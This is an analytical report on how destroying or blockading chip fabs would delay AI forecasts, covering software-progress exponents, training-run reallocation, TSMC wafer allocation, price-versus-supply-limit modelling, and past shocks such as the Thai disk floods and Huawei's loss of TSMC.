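Destroying data centres would still slow software progress, because AI researchers run on chips too. In Forethought's median settings, the pace of software progress is proportional to experiment compute to the power 0.3 times the number of AI researchers to the power 0.3. If a war destroyed 60% of the installed chips, both would fall to 40% of their previous level. The pace would then be 0.4^0.6 = 58% of what it would have been, so the eightfold speed-up would become about 4.6-fold. In the simulation, halving the initial speed doubles how long the whole process takes, so progress that would have taken a year would take about 21 months.

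Other estimates of the role of experiments are in the same range. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.22. The AI Futures Project's surveys imply about 0.4. With these exponents, losing 60% of experiment compute alone slows software research by 18% to 31% at first.

The main objection is that these exponents might not hold when labour becomes extremely plentiful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest arguments against rapid progress from software alone, since beyond some point researchers may be unable to work faster without more compute for experiments. If the second estimate from Whitfill and Wu is right, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. In Epoch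 AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the answer depends on whether the most important advances need a lot of compute to show their benefits. Data could be another limit, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow the process without stopping it.

The feedback loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of only 9% per point since early 2025, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising and could pass 15% before long.

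AI research is also becoming a large user of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, AI systems doing research would compete for chips with their own experiments.

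## Would the largest training run fall as much as the world's chip stock?

The largest training run probably wouldn't fall as much at first. It uses only about 2% of the world's AI compute for about four months, so a developer can make it bigger for a while even if nobody makes new chips. In the example below, the chip stock stays flat for three years and the largest run still grows 12-fold. That much growth would take just over three years at 2.2 times a year, but only a year and a half at 5 times a year.

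### From the world's stock to one run

The size of a run is a product:

largest run = world stock × developer's share × research share × run's share of research chips × length

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million of them (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), or 11%. Google DeepMind was close behind and may have had more.

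OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half to serve users. Anthropic uses a larger share for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

The run's share of research chips is harder to estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the runs that produced released models at 9.6% of research compute spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These are averages over a year, and a run takes a much larger share while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents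 that year, so it had roughly 210,000 midway through the run, and about three-quarters of its compute went to research. GPT-4.5 therefore used between about a quarter and two-thirds of OpenAI's research chips, with a middle estimate of 40%.

Multiplying these shares gives a training run on about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over four months, the run would use 1.4 million H100-months, or around 10^27 operations if the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed.

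Changes in the shares strongly affect forecasts even without a war. Dean projected that the largest run ending in March 2027 would be about five times the size of the previous one, ending in February 2026. Growth in the world's chip stock accounts for only about half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from a larger share for the leading company and a longer run.

The shares can also fall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its new flagship model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore had more room to scale up its largest training run at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

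### How far could each share rise?

In normal times, a company raises its share of the world's compute by buying or renting more of the new chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world, they would double their share in 2.5 years. If chip production halted, a company could grow only by getting chips that somebody else is using.

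A developer could rent chips from other developers. Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter as many as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes smaller deals of this kind. Mergers could give one developer even more compute, since the five best-equipped developers together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone.

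A government could pool even more compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is 6.5 times OpenAI's share. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes an estimate that a US national project could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. But that estimate assumes spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and the money couldn't buy new chips if the fabs that made them were gone.

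Moving chips from serving users to research is easier, because the company already controls them. Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* describes xAI moving compute the other way, towards users, when demand for Grok 3 jumped in India.

A company could also cut experiments and put more of its research chips into one run, though the network between the chips may limit the size of that run. Dean doubted that OpenAI could link its data centres well enough in 2024 to train on much more than a single cluster of about 100,000 H100s.

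Finally, the run could last longer. The first three runs in Dean's projection take eight to twelve months, two to three times as long as GPT-4.5's, though the last two take only about five. But an eight-month run has to start four months earlier than a four-month run to finish on the same date, so it uses older training methods. If software efficiency triples every year, doubling the length raises effective compute only about 1.4-fold.

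Here is one fairly aggressive reallocation:

| | At the shock | After reallocation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's share of the world's stock | 11% | 22% | 2 times |
| Share of its compute used for research | 50% | 75% | 1.5 times |
| Share of research chips in the largest run | 40% | 80% | 2 times |
| Length of the run | 4 months | 8 months | 2 times |
| Largest run, in H100-months | 1.4 million | 17 million | 12 times |

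The enlarged run would need 2.1 million H100-equivalents working together. That is more than the 1.4 million planned for xAI's Colossus 2, so the developer would have to train across several sites. If it could use only 1.4 million, the gain would be 8-fold instead of 12-fold.

### When does the slack run out?

Suppose all chip production stops for three years and no chips fail. If the largest run was going to grow 2.2 times a year, like the stock, it needs to be 10.6 times as large by the end of the halt. The slack covers this and would last for 3.2 years. If the run was going to grow 5 times a year, the slack runs out after 1.5 years, in the middle of the second year. The run then stays the same size until production restarts. (This ignores the extra months that a longer run takes.)

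Epoch AI makes a similar point about the slowdown it projects in compute growth. A company whose total compute grows more slowly because of longer lead times could still increase its training compute about fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of the total.

OpenAI's 2024 figures support this. Its final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending. If total compute grows 2.2 times a year and training compute grows 5 times, that share would have to rise to 16% after one year, 37% after two and 83% after three. Two years look feasible, but a third would leave little compute for serving users or running experiments.

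There may be less slack than this, because Dean estimates that training used 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. This estimate is rougher and seems to cover more than the final runs of released models. But if it is closer to the truth, training could grow only 2.5-fold before it took all of the company's compute. If the stock stayed flat and training grew 5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about seven months.

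Developers can also use the slack only once. If a forecaster keeps all the shares constant in the original forecast and lets them rise only after the war, a three-year halt delays neither milestone in the running example. That is too optimistic, because developers would probably have raised some of the shares without the war.

Suppose instead that the original forecast already has the largest run growing 5-fold a year until the 12-fold slack is gone, and 2.2-fold a year after that. A three-year halt still does not delay a run 3 times as large. But a run 100 times as large starts 5.7 years after the shock instead of 2.9, a delay of 2.8 years. For even larger runs, the delay is the full three years, because the developer would have used up its slack even without the halt.

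### What would a bigger run cost?

Taking chips away from users costs revenue when demand already exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even with record spending, the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* mentions developers' complaints about rate limits and blocked tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they need that revenue to keep them. A developer that turned away half its customers might be unable to pay the rent, and the cloud companies could then lease the chips to someone who would serve those customers. The developer's share of the world's compute would then fall instead of doubling. Government money or higher prices for the remaining users could prevent this.

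Anthropic also has less to gain than OpenAI from shifting compute from customers to research. If less than a third of its compute serves customers, shifting all of that share would raise research compute by no more than about half.

Cutting experiments slows software progress, and it may also limit how large a run is worth doing. OpenAI could have made GPT-5's training run bigger by scaling up its new post-training methods, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments than the company had time or compute for, or training data it didn't have. A developer that stopped most of its experiments to free chips for one huge run might not know how to use those chips well.

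The chips would also get older. When the stock grows 2.2-fold a year and nobody retires chips, 79% of the compute is in chips less than two years old. After a three-year halt in production, every chip would be at least three years old, and the average age would rise from 1.3 to 4.3 years.

Older chips use more power for the same work. By Dean's figures, Nvidia's Rubin does six times as many operations as an H100 for 3.3 times the power, so an H100 uses 1.8 times as much power per operation. This probably wouldn't force owners to switch old chips off. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about a kilowatt. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 8 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs around $2 an hour. Electricity would also be easier to get, since power companies were preparing for a much larger stock of chips.

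Breakdowns are a more serious problem, because owners couldn't buy replacements. With growth of 2.2 times a year, the slack in the example would last 2.8 years instead of 3.2 if 10% of chips failed each year. It would last 2.2 years at GATE's retirement rate of 30%, which is probably too high for a shortage.

### Which quantity should a forecast shock?

A forecast should apply the shock to whatever quantity defines its milestone. The more specific that quantity is, the more room there is to protect it by taking chips from other uses:

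| What the milestone depends on | Where extra compute could come from | Possible gain | How long it replaces growth of 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Other companies, users, experiments and a longer run | 12 times | 3.2 years |
| One company's research compute | Other companies and users | 3 times | 1.4 years |
| One company's total compute | Other companies | 2 times | 10½ months |
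| AI use across the economy | Research at the leading developers | About 1.2 times | 3 months |

The five developers use 38% of the world's compute. The last row assumes that half of this goes to research, as at OpenAI, and that the developers give up all of that research. That would free 19% of the world's stock.

The milestones in Cotra's 2020 report depend on the size of a single training run, so a short halt in chip production might barely change their dates. A forecaster using that model should first reduce the world's chip stock, then let the largest run's share of it rise to a stated limit, and enter the resulting path for the largest run. Milestones in the AI Futures Project's model also depend on compute for experiments, so moving that compute to a larger training run doesn't keep them on schedule. The input to that model should be the leading company's total compute, with a separate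 assumption about how much of it goes to research.

For milestones that require many AI workers, the effect of losing chip factories depends on where those workers run. Dean expected the leading company to run 600,000 copies of a very capable AI researcher in late 2027 on 6% of its compute, and to use 35% for their experiments. One company could therefore automate its research without a large share of the world's chips, as long as it kept its own.

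Wide use of AI in the economy, by contrast, could take up much of the world's chip stock. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce about 520 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day with a leading open model and requests of medium length. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need up to 350 trillion a day, or two-thirds of that capacity. With the very long requests that AI agents often make, capacity falls to 43 trillion a day, about an eighth of what the engineers would need.

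Epoch AI also finds that demand is growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so the world has no obvious spare capacity for wider use. Better software would help, but a halt in chip production would reduce wider use almost immediately. If transformative AI means AI that changes the whole economy, the forecast should apply the shock to the chip stock itself, with little or no allowance for reallocation. Taking chips from users for a bigger training run delays that economic milestone, even if it keeps the training milestone on time.

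## Is a chip shortage better modelled as a high price or a fixed limit?

A fixed limit is the better model for the first two or three years after a loss of fabs, because even very rich buyers can't make new fabs open much sooner. After that, high prices start to increase supply. The choice matters most if AI budgets rise after the shock. If the price of compute triples and AI companies triple their budgets, they lose no compute in a price model, even with most of the world's fabs gone.

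### Two ways to enter the same loss

A spending-based model calculates chip output as budgets multiplied by operations per dollar, so it represents lost fabs as a higher price for compute. A quantity-based model instead caps output at what the surviving fabs can make, however much buyers pay.

After a 60% loss, the two agree if budgets stay on plan and the forecaster makes compute 2.5 times as expensive. Each dollar then buys 40% of what it would have bought, which is exactly what the fabs can make. If budgets change, the price has to change too:

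price increase = change in budgets / share of output left

The table shows what goes wrong when a forecaster triples the price without checking it against the ceiling.

| AI budgets after the shock | Output if the price triples | Output the fabs can make | Price at which buyers can afford exactly that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 1.2 times | 40% | 40% | 3 times |
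| 1.7 times | 57% | 40% | 4.25 times |
| 3 times | 100% | 40% | 7.5 times |

The bottom row is impossible, since the extra money would only push up the price. The top row has a milder problem, because some chips would go unsold at triple the price and sellers would lower it.

The two models also differ over time. If compute becomes 2.5 times as expensive permanently and budgets grow as planned, output is always 40% of the plan. This is the permanent output loss in the level-drop calculation, which delays the near milestone by 10½ months and the far one by 1.15 years. But for this to happen, the surviving fabs' output must keep growing 2.2-fold a year.

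Suppose instead that the number of wafers stays fixed at 40% of its old level and only chip designs improve, at Dean's rate of 1.35 times a year. A price model would reproduce this only if compute cost 2.5 times its planned price at first, about 4 times after one year and almost 11 times after three. Neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model includes fabs, so a forecaster using either one would have to enter a rising series of prices like this.

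### Who gets the scarce wafers?

The 60% in the running example is a loss of AI chips. A war might instead remove 60% of all leading-edge wafers, including those for phones and PCs. AI companies could then reduce their loss by outbidding the other buyers. They can afford to, partly because the cost of making a chip is still quite small compared with that of the whole system, as Stratechery points out. If wafers made up 10% of the price of an AI server, tripling the wafer price would raise the server's price by only 20%.

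How much this helps depends on how many wafers AI already uses. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts high-performance computing at 66% of revenue and smartphones at 22%. AI's share of revenue is at most 66%, because high-performance computing also includes PC processors and game console chips, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*.

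Recent growth gives a rough floor for AI's share of TSMC's revenue. High-performance computing made up 57% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when the total was smaller. By the second quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue had risen by about $7.7 billion, which is 19% of TSMC's revenue that quarter. If AI accounts for most of that growth, its full share must be larger, because AI chips were already a big business in 2025. A third of total revenue is a reasonable guess.

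AI's share of advanced production is higher. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77% of TSMC's wafer revenue in that quarter. By the third quarter this share had risen to 79%, including 41% from the 2- and 3-nanometre processes (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). If all AI chips use these advanced processes, AI's third of total revenue is a little over 40% of advanced revenue. AI's share of advanced wafers is probably somewhat lower, because AI customers also pay TSMC for packaging.

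The next table shows the effects of a 60% loss of advanced wafers for different starting shares held by AI companies. In one case, AI companies take every surviving wafer they need. In the other, all other buyers together keep a quarter of their old supply. The delays shown are for the second case.

| AI's share of advanced wafers before the shock | AI's loss if it can take every wafer | AI's loss if others keep a quarter | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times |
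|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | none | none |
| 40% | none | 38% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 60% | 33% | 50% | 8 months | 10½ months |
| 86% (all high-performance computing) | 53% | 58% | 10 months | 13 months |

In 2023, when AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity, AI companies could have gone through such a shock with hardly any loss of supply. Now that their share is around 40%, they could avoid a loss only by taking every remaining advanced wafer. If 90% of capacity were lost, which is closer to what a war in the next year or two would cause, taking every remaining wafer would still leave them with only a quarter of their previous supply.

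The delays are also minimums, because they assume that AI chip output keeps growing at its old rate. That becomes harder once AI companies have no more wafers to take from other products. If the number of AI chips kept growing 1.65-fold a year, as Dean projected, AI companies would need every surviving wafer after about 17 months at a starting share of 20%, and immediately at 40%.

AI may already be taking chip capacity from phones. Smartphones fell from 30% of TSMC's revenue to 22% over three quarters, but this exaggerates the drop because the comparison starts in a third quarter, when phone makers usually buy more. TSMC is also converting N5 machines to make N3 chips, so it can move some capacity between processes.

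But AI companies that win a phone maker's wafers also need a suitable chip design and packaging. C.C. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. AI data centres also need ordinary processors, which use the same advanced wafers, so AI companies couldn't use all the wafers they won for AI accelerators.

### What can override the highest bid?

TSMC doesn't auction its wafers, so the highest bidder often doesn't get them. Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. TSMC works with customers to divide up the supply, and checks the progress of their data centres to make sure the chips won't sit in storage. It also treats their forecasts with some suspicion, and Wei suggested that the customers' stated needs don't add up to the real total.

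The price of a wafer is therefore a poor measure of how severe the shortage is. On the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for the newest chips was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big. A forecaster who saw moderate wafer prices after a war might wrongly conclude that AI companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

Long-term agreements have a similar effect. TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead, and says it takes more than five years to develop a process and product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. A company with a finished design and reserved capacity in Arizona might keep its supply after a war, while a richer company with all its orders in Taiwan got nothing. Zhuo and Tiew, who study investment in chip factories, also model the industry as contracts between manufacturers and particular clients.

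Governments can overrule prices and contracts. Export controls keep some buyers out of the market however much they offer, which leaves more chips for everyone else. These controls change which companies lose compute, but not how many chips the fabs can make.

Priority orders could hurt AI companies more directly. The US Defense Production Act lets the government put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, and in a war the government might also want chips for telecoms or medical equipment. If governments reserved a tenth of the surviving wafers, the most AI companies could get would fall by a tenth. But a government that saw AI as a weapon might put AI companies first.

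Most of these rules make it harder for AI companies to avoid a shortage by paying more. If 60% of wafers were lost and AI's share of demand were the same as today, a cut of about 40% to 60% in AI's supply seems more realistic than no cut. The upper end applies if suppliers reduce every customer's supply by the same percentage.

### What do published estimates assume?

The best-known price estimate comes from a 2023 working paper by Lin Jones and other economists at the US International Trade Commission. According to ITIF's summary, a major disruption to chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price US producers pay for logic chips by 59%, while domestic chip production would rise by at most 5% because of limits on capacity. This estimate is close to the fixed-limit view, since the price rises because supply is lost and little replaces it.

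The price of AI chips would probably rise by much more than 59%, especially if AI companies increased their budgets. The 59% estimate covers all logic chips, and Taiwan makes only 44% of the logic chips that the United States imports, compared with about 90% of the most advanced ones. Using 59% as the price rise for AI compute would therefore be a mistake. On unchanged budgets, it would cut purchases by 37% and delay the two milestones by only five and seven months.

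ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) uses a pure price model. It estimates that a 50% tariff on chip imports would cost the United States 0.40% of GDP in the first year and 1.94% in the tenth. A price model suits a tariff but not a missile strike on fabs, because under a tariff the fabs keep running and anyone willing to pay the tax can still buy their chips.

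In its 2024 estimate of the cost of a Taiwan conflict, carried by The Columbian, Bloomberg Economics by contrast assumed that manufacturers have to cut production in line with the supply of chips. Production of goods that use the most advanced chips, such as smartphones, falls by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war that also severely restricts supply from South Korea. For goods that use older chips, the cuts are 35% and 62%.

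Bloomberg Economics models the shortage as a fixed limit with equal rationing, so nobody can escape it by paying more. The model could be too pessimistic because, as Bloomberg Economics acknowledges, other countries might increase chip production and manufacturers might find ways around missing parts. It could also be too optimistic, because a product can't ship if even one essential chip is missing. If every industry that uses these chips stopped completely, the war would cost 14% of world GDP instead of 10.2%.

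For AI compute, Bloomberg's approach is better than a tariff model in the first year or two, but it needs an adjustment for the wafers that AI companies could win from other buyers.

### When does the limit turn into a price?

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price with the elasticity of supply, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. In the Trade Commission estimate, a 59% higher price raises US output by at most 5%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1. With this response included, the earlier formula becomes:

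price increase = (change in budgets / share of output left)^(1 / (1 + elasticity))

Suppose fabs lose 60% of output and AI budgets triple. With a supply elasticity of zero, the price rises 7.5-fold and output stays at 40% of its old level. With an elasticity of 0.1, the price rises 6.2-fold and output reaches 48%, so tripling budgets still recovers very little. If the elasticity eventually rose to 1, the price would settle at 2.7 times its old level and output would exceed its pre-shock level. The value of 1 is only an illustration, but it shows how budgets that barely raise output at first can raise it much more once supply has had time to respond.

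Stratechery traces the current shortage to TSMC's capital spending, which fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the AI boom was starting. TSMC is now spending much more, but given the lead times for new fabs, the limit seems to last at least two to three years, even for an experienced company with its organisation intact.

High prices might also bring in less new capacity than they do in a simple model. Wei said that inflation in the price of chipmaking tools was one reason for TSMC's bigger 2026 budget, so some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. Building a fab is also risky, because nearly all the cost comes before the first sale. After a blockade, Samsung or Intel might hesitate to build fabs that would face cheap Taiwanese competition as soon as shipping resumed. They would have less reason to hesitate if the Taiwanese fabs had been destroyed.

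The natural way to combine the two models is to fix the number of wafers at first and later let it rise with the price. Each year, the forecaster calculates how many chips AI budgets could buy at the planned price and how many the surviving and new fabs could make for AI, then uses the lower figure. The budget figure could be the lower one because a war could also cause a financial crash. If AI budgets fell by 70%, companies would want fewer chips than the remaining fabs could make.

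The table compares the options for a 60% loss of AI chip output. While the number of wafers is fixed, chips still improve by a factor of 1.35 each year.

| How the forecaster enters the loss | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Price 2.5 times as high, budgets also 2.5 times as high | none | none |
| Price 2.5 times as high, budgets as planned | 10½ months | 1.15 years |
| Wafers fixed for three years, then output grows 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
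| Wafers fixed for three years, then output grows 2.2 times a year | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Wafers fixed for good | 2.2 years | 9.3 years |

The near milestone arrives a little over two years late in all three cases with fixed wafers, because most of the wait comes before new fabs open. How strongly chipmakers respond to high prices matters much more for the far milestone. Growth of 3 times a year would take an exceptional building effort, but a permanent limit is even less plausible, since it assumes that nobody ever builds another fab despite years of very high prices.

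## What shape did past chip and hardware shocks take?

In most past shocks, manufacturers regained their old output within days or months, but prices often took much longer to recover. After floods in Thailand in 2011, disk makers took about 11 months to restore shipments. The price per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level, and in 2017 it was still more than three years behind its pre-flood trend. Huawei lost its supplier, TSMC, in 2020 without losing any factories. It is now about four years behind Nvidia in AI chips, and the gap isn't closing.

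### What happens when the fabs survive?

An earthquake on September 21, 1999 cut the power to the science park in Hsinchu, where Taiwan had 28 fabs. TSMC (1999) announced the same day that its buildings, cooling and water systems had withstood the shaking. The company got full power back on day five, according to Semiconductor Digest. Its wafer production was 20% of normal that day and 90% on day eight. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, recovered about as fast. Its *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) appeared six days after the earthquake.

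If TSMC made nothing until day five and production then rose steadily, it lost about six days of output, or 1.6% of a year's output. Later earthquakes did less harm. TrendForce estimated that the April 2024 earthquake would reduce that quarter's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, by at most about 1%, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*. Chipmakers used spare capacity and inventory to make up for output lost in another earthquake in December 2025, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*.

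The six days don't count any wafers that the earthquake ruined, and ruined wafers can be a bigger loss than the stoppage itself. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives two examples from Toshiba flash memory fabs. In December 2010, the voltage at one fab dipped for 0.07 seconds. The fab was fully running again after two days but lost 20% of its output for the quarter, or about 18 days' worth. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at another fab reduced the world's flash memory output that quarter by an estimated 16%. The total loss in 1999 could therefore have been several weeks of output.

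Prices can also rise far more than the damage seems to justify. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan destroyed the source of at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. The industry identified plenty of alternatives within a week, but memory was already getting scarce and speculators rushed to buy. The open-market price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, while big companies with long-term contracts paid about 50% more than in May. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, although one analyst attributes its length to other causes.

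### Did disk prices return to their old trend after the Thai floods?

In October 2011 floods hit Thailand, which made about a quarter of the world's hard disks. World shipments fell 29% in the fourth quarter, as Eddy reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (2012). The drop exceeded Thailand's share, probably because the floods also shut factories that made parts for disks assembled elsewhere. Western Digital, one of the largest disk makers, restarted a flooded plant in December, but other plants stayed shut until March. World shipments recovered by September 2012.

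Prices took about twice as long to recover. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk, paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011 and as much as 6 cents after the floods. It didn't pay 4 cents again until September 2013 (Klein 2013, *Farming Hard Drives*). Industry observers had predicted a recovery within three months to a year. Prices for the cheapest consumer disks took even longer to recover. At the prices in *Slowing Moore's Law*, a dollar bought 29 gigabytes in March 2011, 22 in March 2013 and 30 in March 2014.

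The price returned to its old level after two to three years, but it then fell more slowly than before. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or 26% a year. Between January 2015 and January 2017 it fell 26% in total, or 14% a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

*Slowing Moore's Law* also found no sign in the prices of a burst of fast progress in between, even though disk makers could continue their research while their factories were under water. From March 2013 to August 2014, the gigabytes a dollar could buy grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, roughly the pace before the floods, so this looks like a level drop.

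The essay estimated that the floods set disks back two years, but it assumed that prices would otherwise have halved every year. Backblaze's costs before the floods were halving only about every 2.3 years. The essay's later predictions therefore failed badly, and some of the shortfall it reported came from assuming an unrealistically fast decline in prices.

### How much of the break did the floods cause?

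Disk technology was already improving more slowly before the floods. DSHR's Blog (2012) cites Western Digital as saying that growth in the amount of data disks hold per unit of area had slowed from 40% to 20% a year over the previous few years, because the recording method was nearing its limit. In logarithmic terms, growth fell by 46%, which almost exactly matches the slowdown in Backblaze's cost data. The slower growth after 2013 can therefore be explained without the floods.

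The floods did raise the level of prices, though. On the old trend, a gigabyte would have cost Backblaze 2.2 cents by September 2013. At the slower rate seen later, it would have cost about 3 cents. The actual price was 4 cents. On a logarithmic scale, slower technology accounts for about half of the gap between 2.2 and 4 cents, and the floods and everything else account for the other half. The split is rough because Backblaze rounded its prices to the nearest cent and the slowdown may not have reached prices by 2011.

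"Everything else" includes mergers, which cut the number of disk makers from five to three between 2011 and 2012. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) attributes the continued high prices after production recovered to these mergers. Western Digital and Seagate had announced their purchases in March and April 2011, before the floods, so the floods didn't cause the mergers.

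It is less clear that the mergers slowed innovation. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compared disk makers before and after the mergers. Seagate increased its research spending and launched more new products, and the cost per gigabyte of its new disks fell. The results for Western Digital were mixed, perhaps because China's competition authority made it run its acquired business separately for two years. The study uses 2017 prices even for disks launched years earlier, so it can't show whether the three remaining companies charged more while disks were scarce.

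Buyers also had no good substitute. Western Digital's chief operating officer estimated that replacing the world's hard disks with flash memory would take another 40 fabs and $400 billion.

### What about shortages with no lost factories?

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 came mostly from a surge in demand. Carmakers cut their orders early in the pandemic, and makers of computers and other electronics took the freed capacity. When car sales recovered, the fabs had little spare capacity. A fire in Japan and a winter storm in Texas then closed some fabs for weeks or months, but the industry still made more chips than before. Goldman Sachs estimated that the shortage, of around 20%, affected 169 industries.

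The price-performance of AI chips shows no lasting damage from the shortage. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 49% a year both from 2016 to 2025, which includes the shortage, and since 2023. New capacity and weaker demand eventually ended the shortage, and by 2023 memory makers had so much unsold stock that they were cutting production.

Memory is scarce again, this time because of AI. In the third quarter of 2026 the world's DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, but shipped only about 4% more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Revenue per unit of memory therefore rose about 4.5-fold. Some of that rise reflects a shift towards more expensive types, but supply still grew very little within a year despite such high prices. These figures imply an elasticity of supply of about 0.03,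 lower than the 0.1 estimated for US chip production.

The shortage began with high-bandwidth memory and other premium types. By June it had spread to almost every kind of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026). Manufacturers keep moving capacity to server memory, so phone makers get less memory and build fewer phones, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Some server customers pay less than the market price because their long-term contracts limit price increases.

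Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 to rise 10–15% from the previous quarter for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash memory. For 2027, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That would compound to a rise of 8–31% over the year. The newest high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, should cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte.

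Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. That would be a much larger loss than any in the shipment figures so far.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending will rise from 47% to 68%. Their spending on everything else would then fall by 9% (1.5 × 32% / 53% = 0.91). A forecaster who multiplied the bigger budgets by the usual compute per dollar would greatly overestimate how much compute the companies could buy.

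So far AI companies have avoided most of the damage by outbidding other buyers, and compute capacity still grew 2.6-fold in the year to November. But the damage may be starting to reach them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

### How far behind did Huawei fall without TSMC?

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its N5 process, until US export controls ended Huawei's orders in late 2020. For the next three years, its flagship phones relied on Qualcomm processors. In late 2023 it returned to its own designs, made by China's leading foundry, SMIC, on a process one generation older than N5. A year later, Fortune (2024) reported that Huawei's newest phone still used 7-nanometre technology and that the company was about five years behind.

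SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which is complicated and expensive. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a recent Huawei phone processor and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an improved version of the generation before N5. Nvidia's Rubin chips will use a version of TSMC's N3 with about 224 million per square millimetre.

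Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to SMIC's next process, N+4, in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could match the density of N5. Huawei would then have needed eight years to regain the transistor density it had in 2020.

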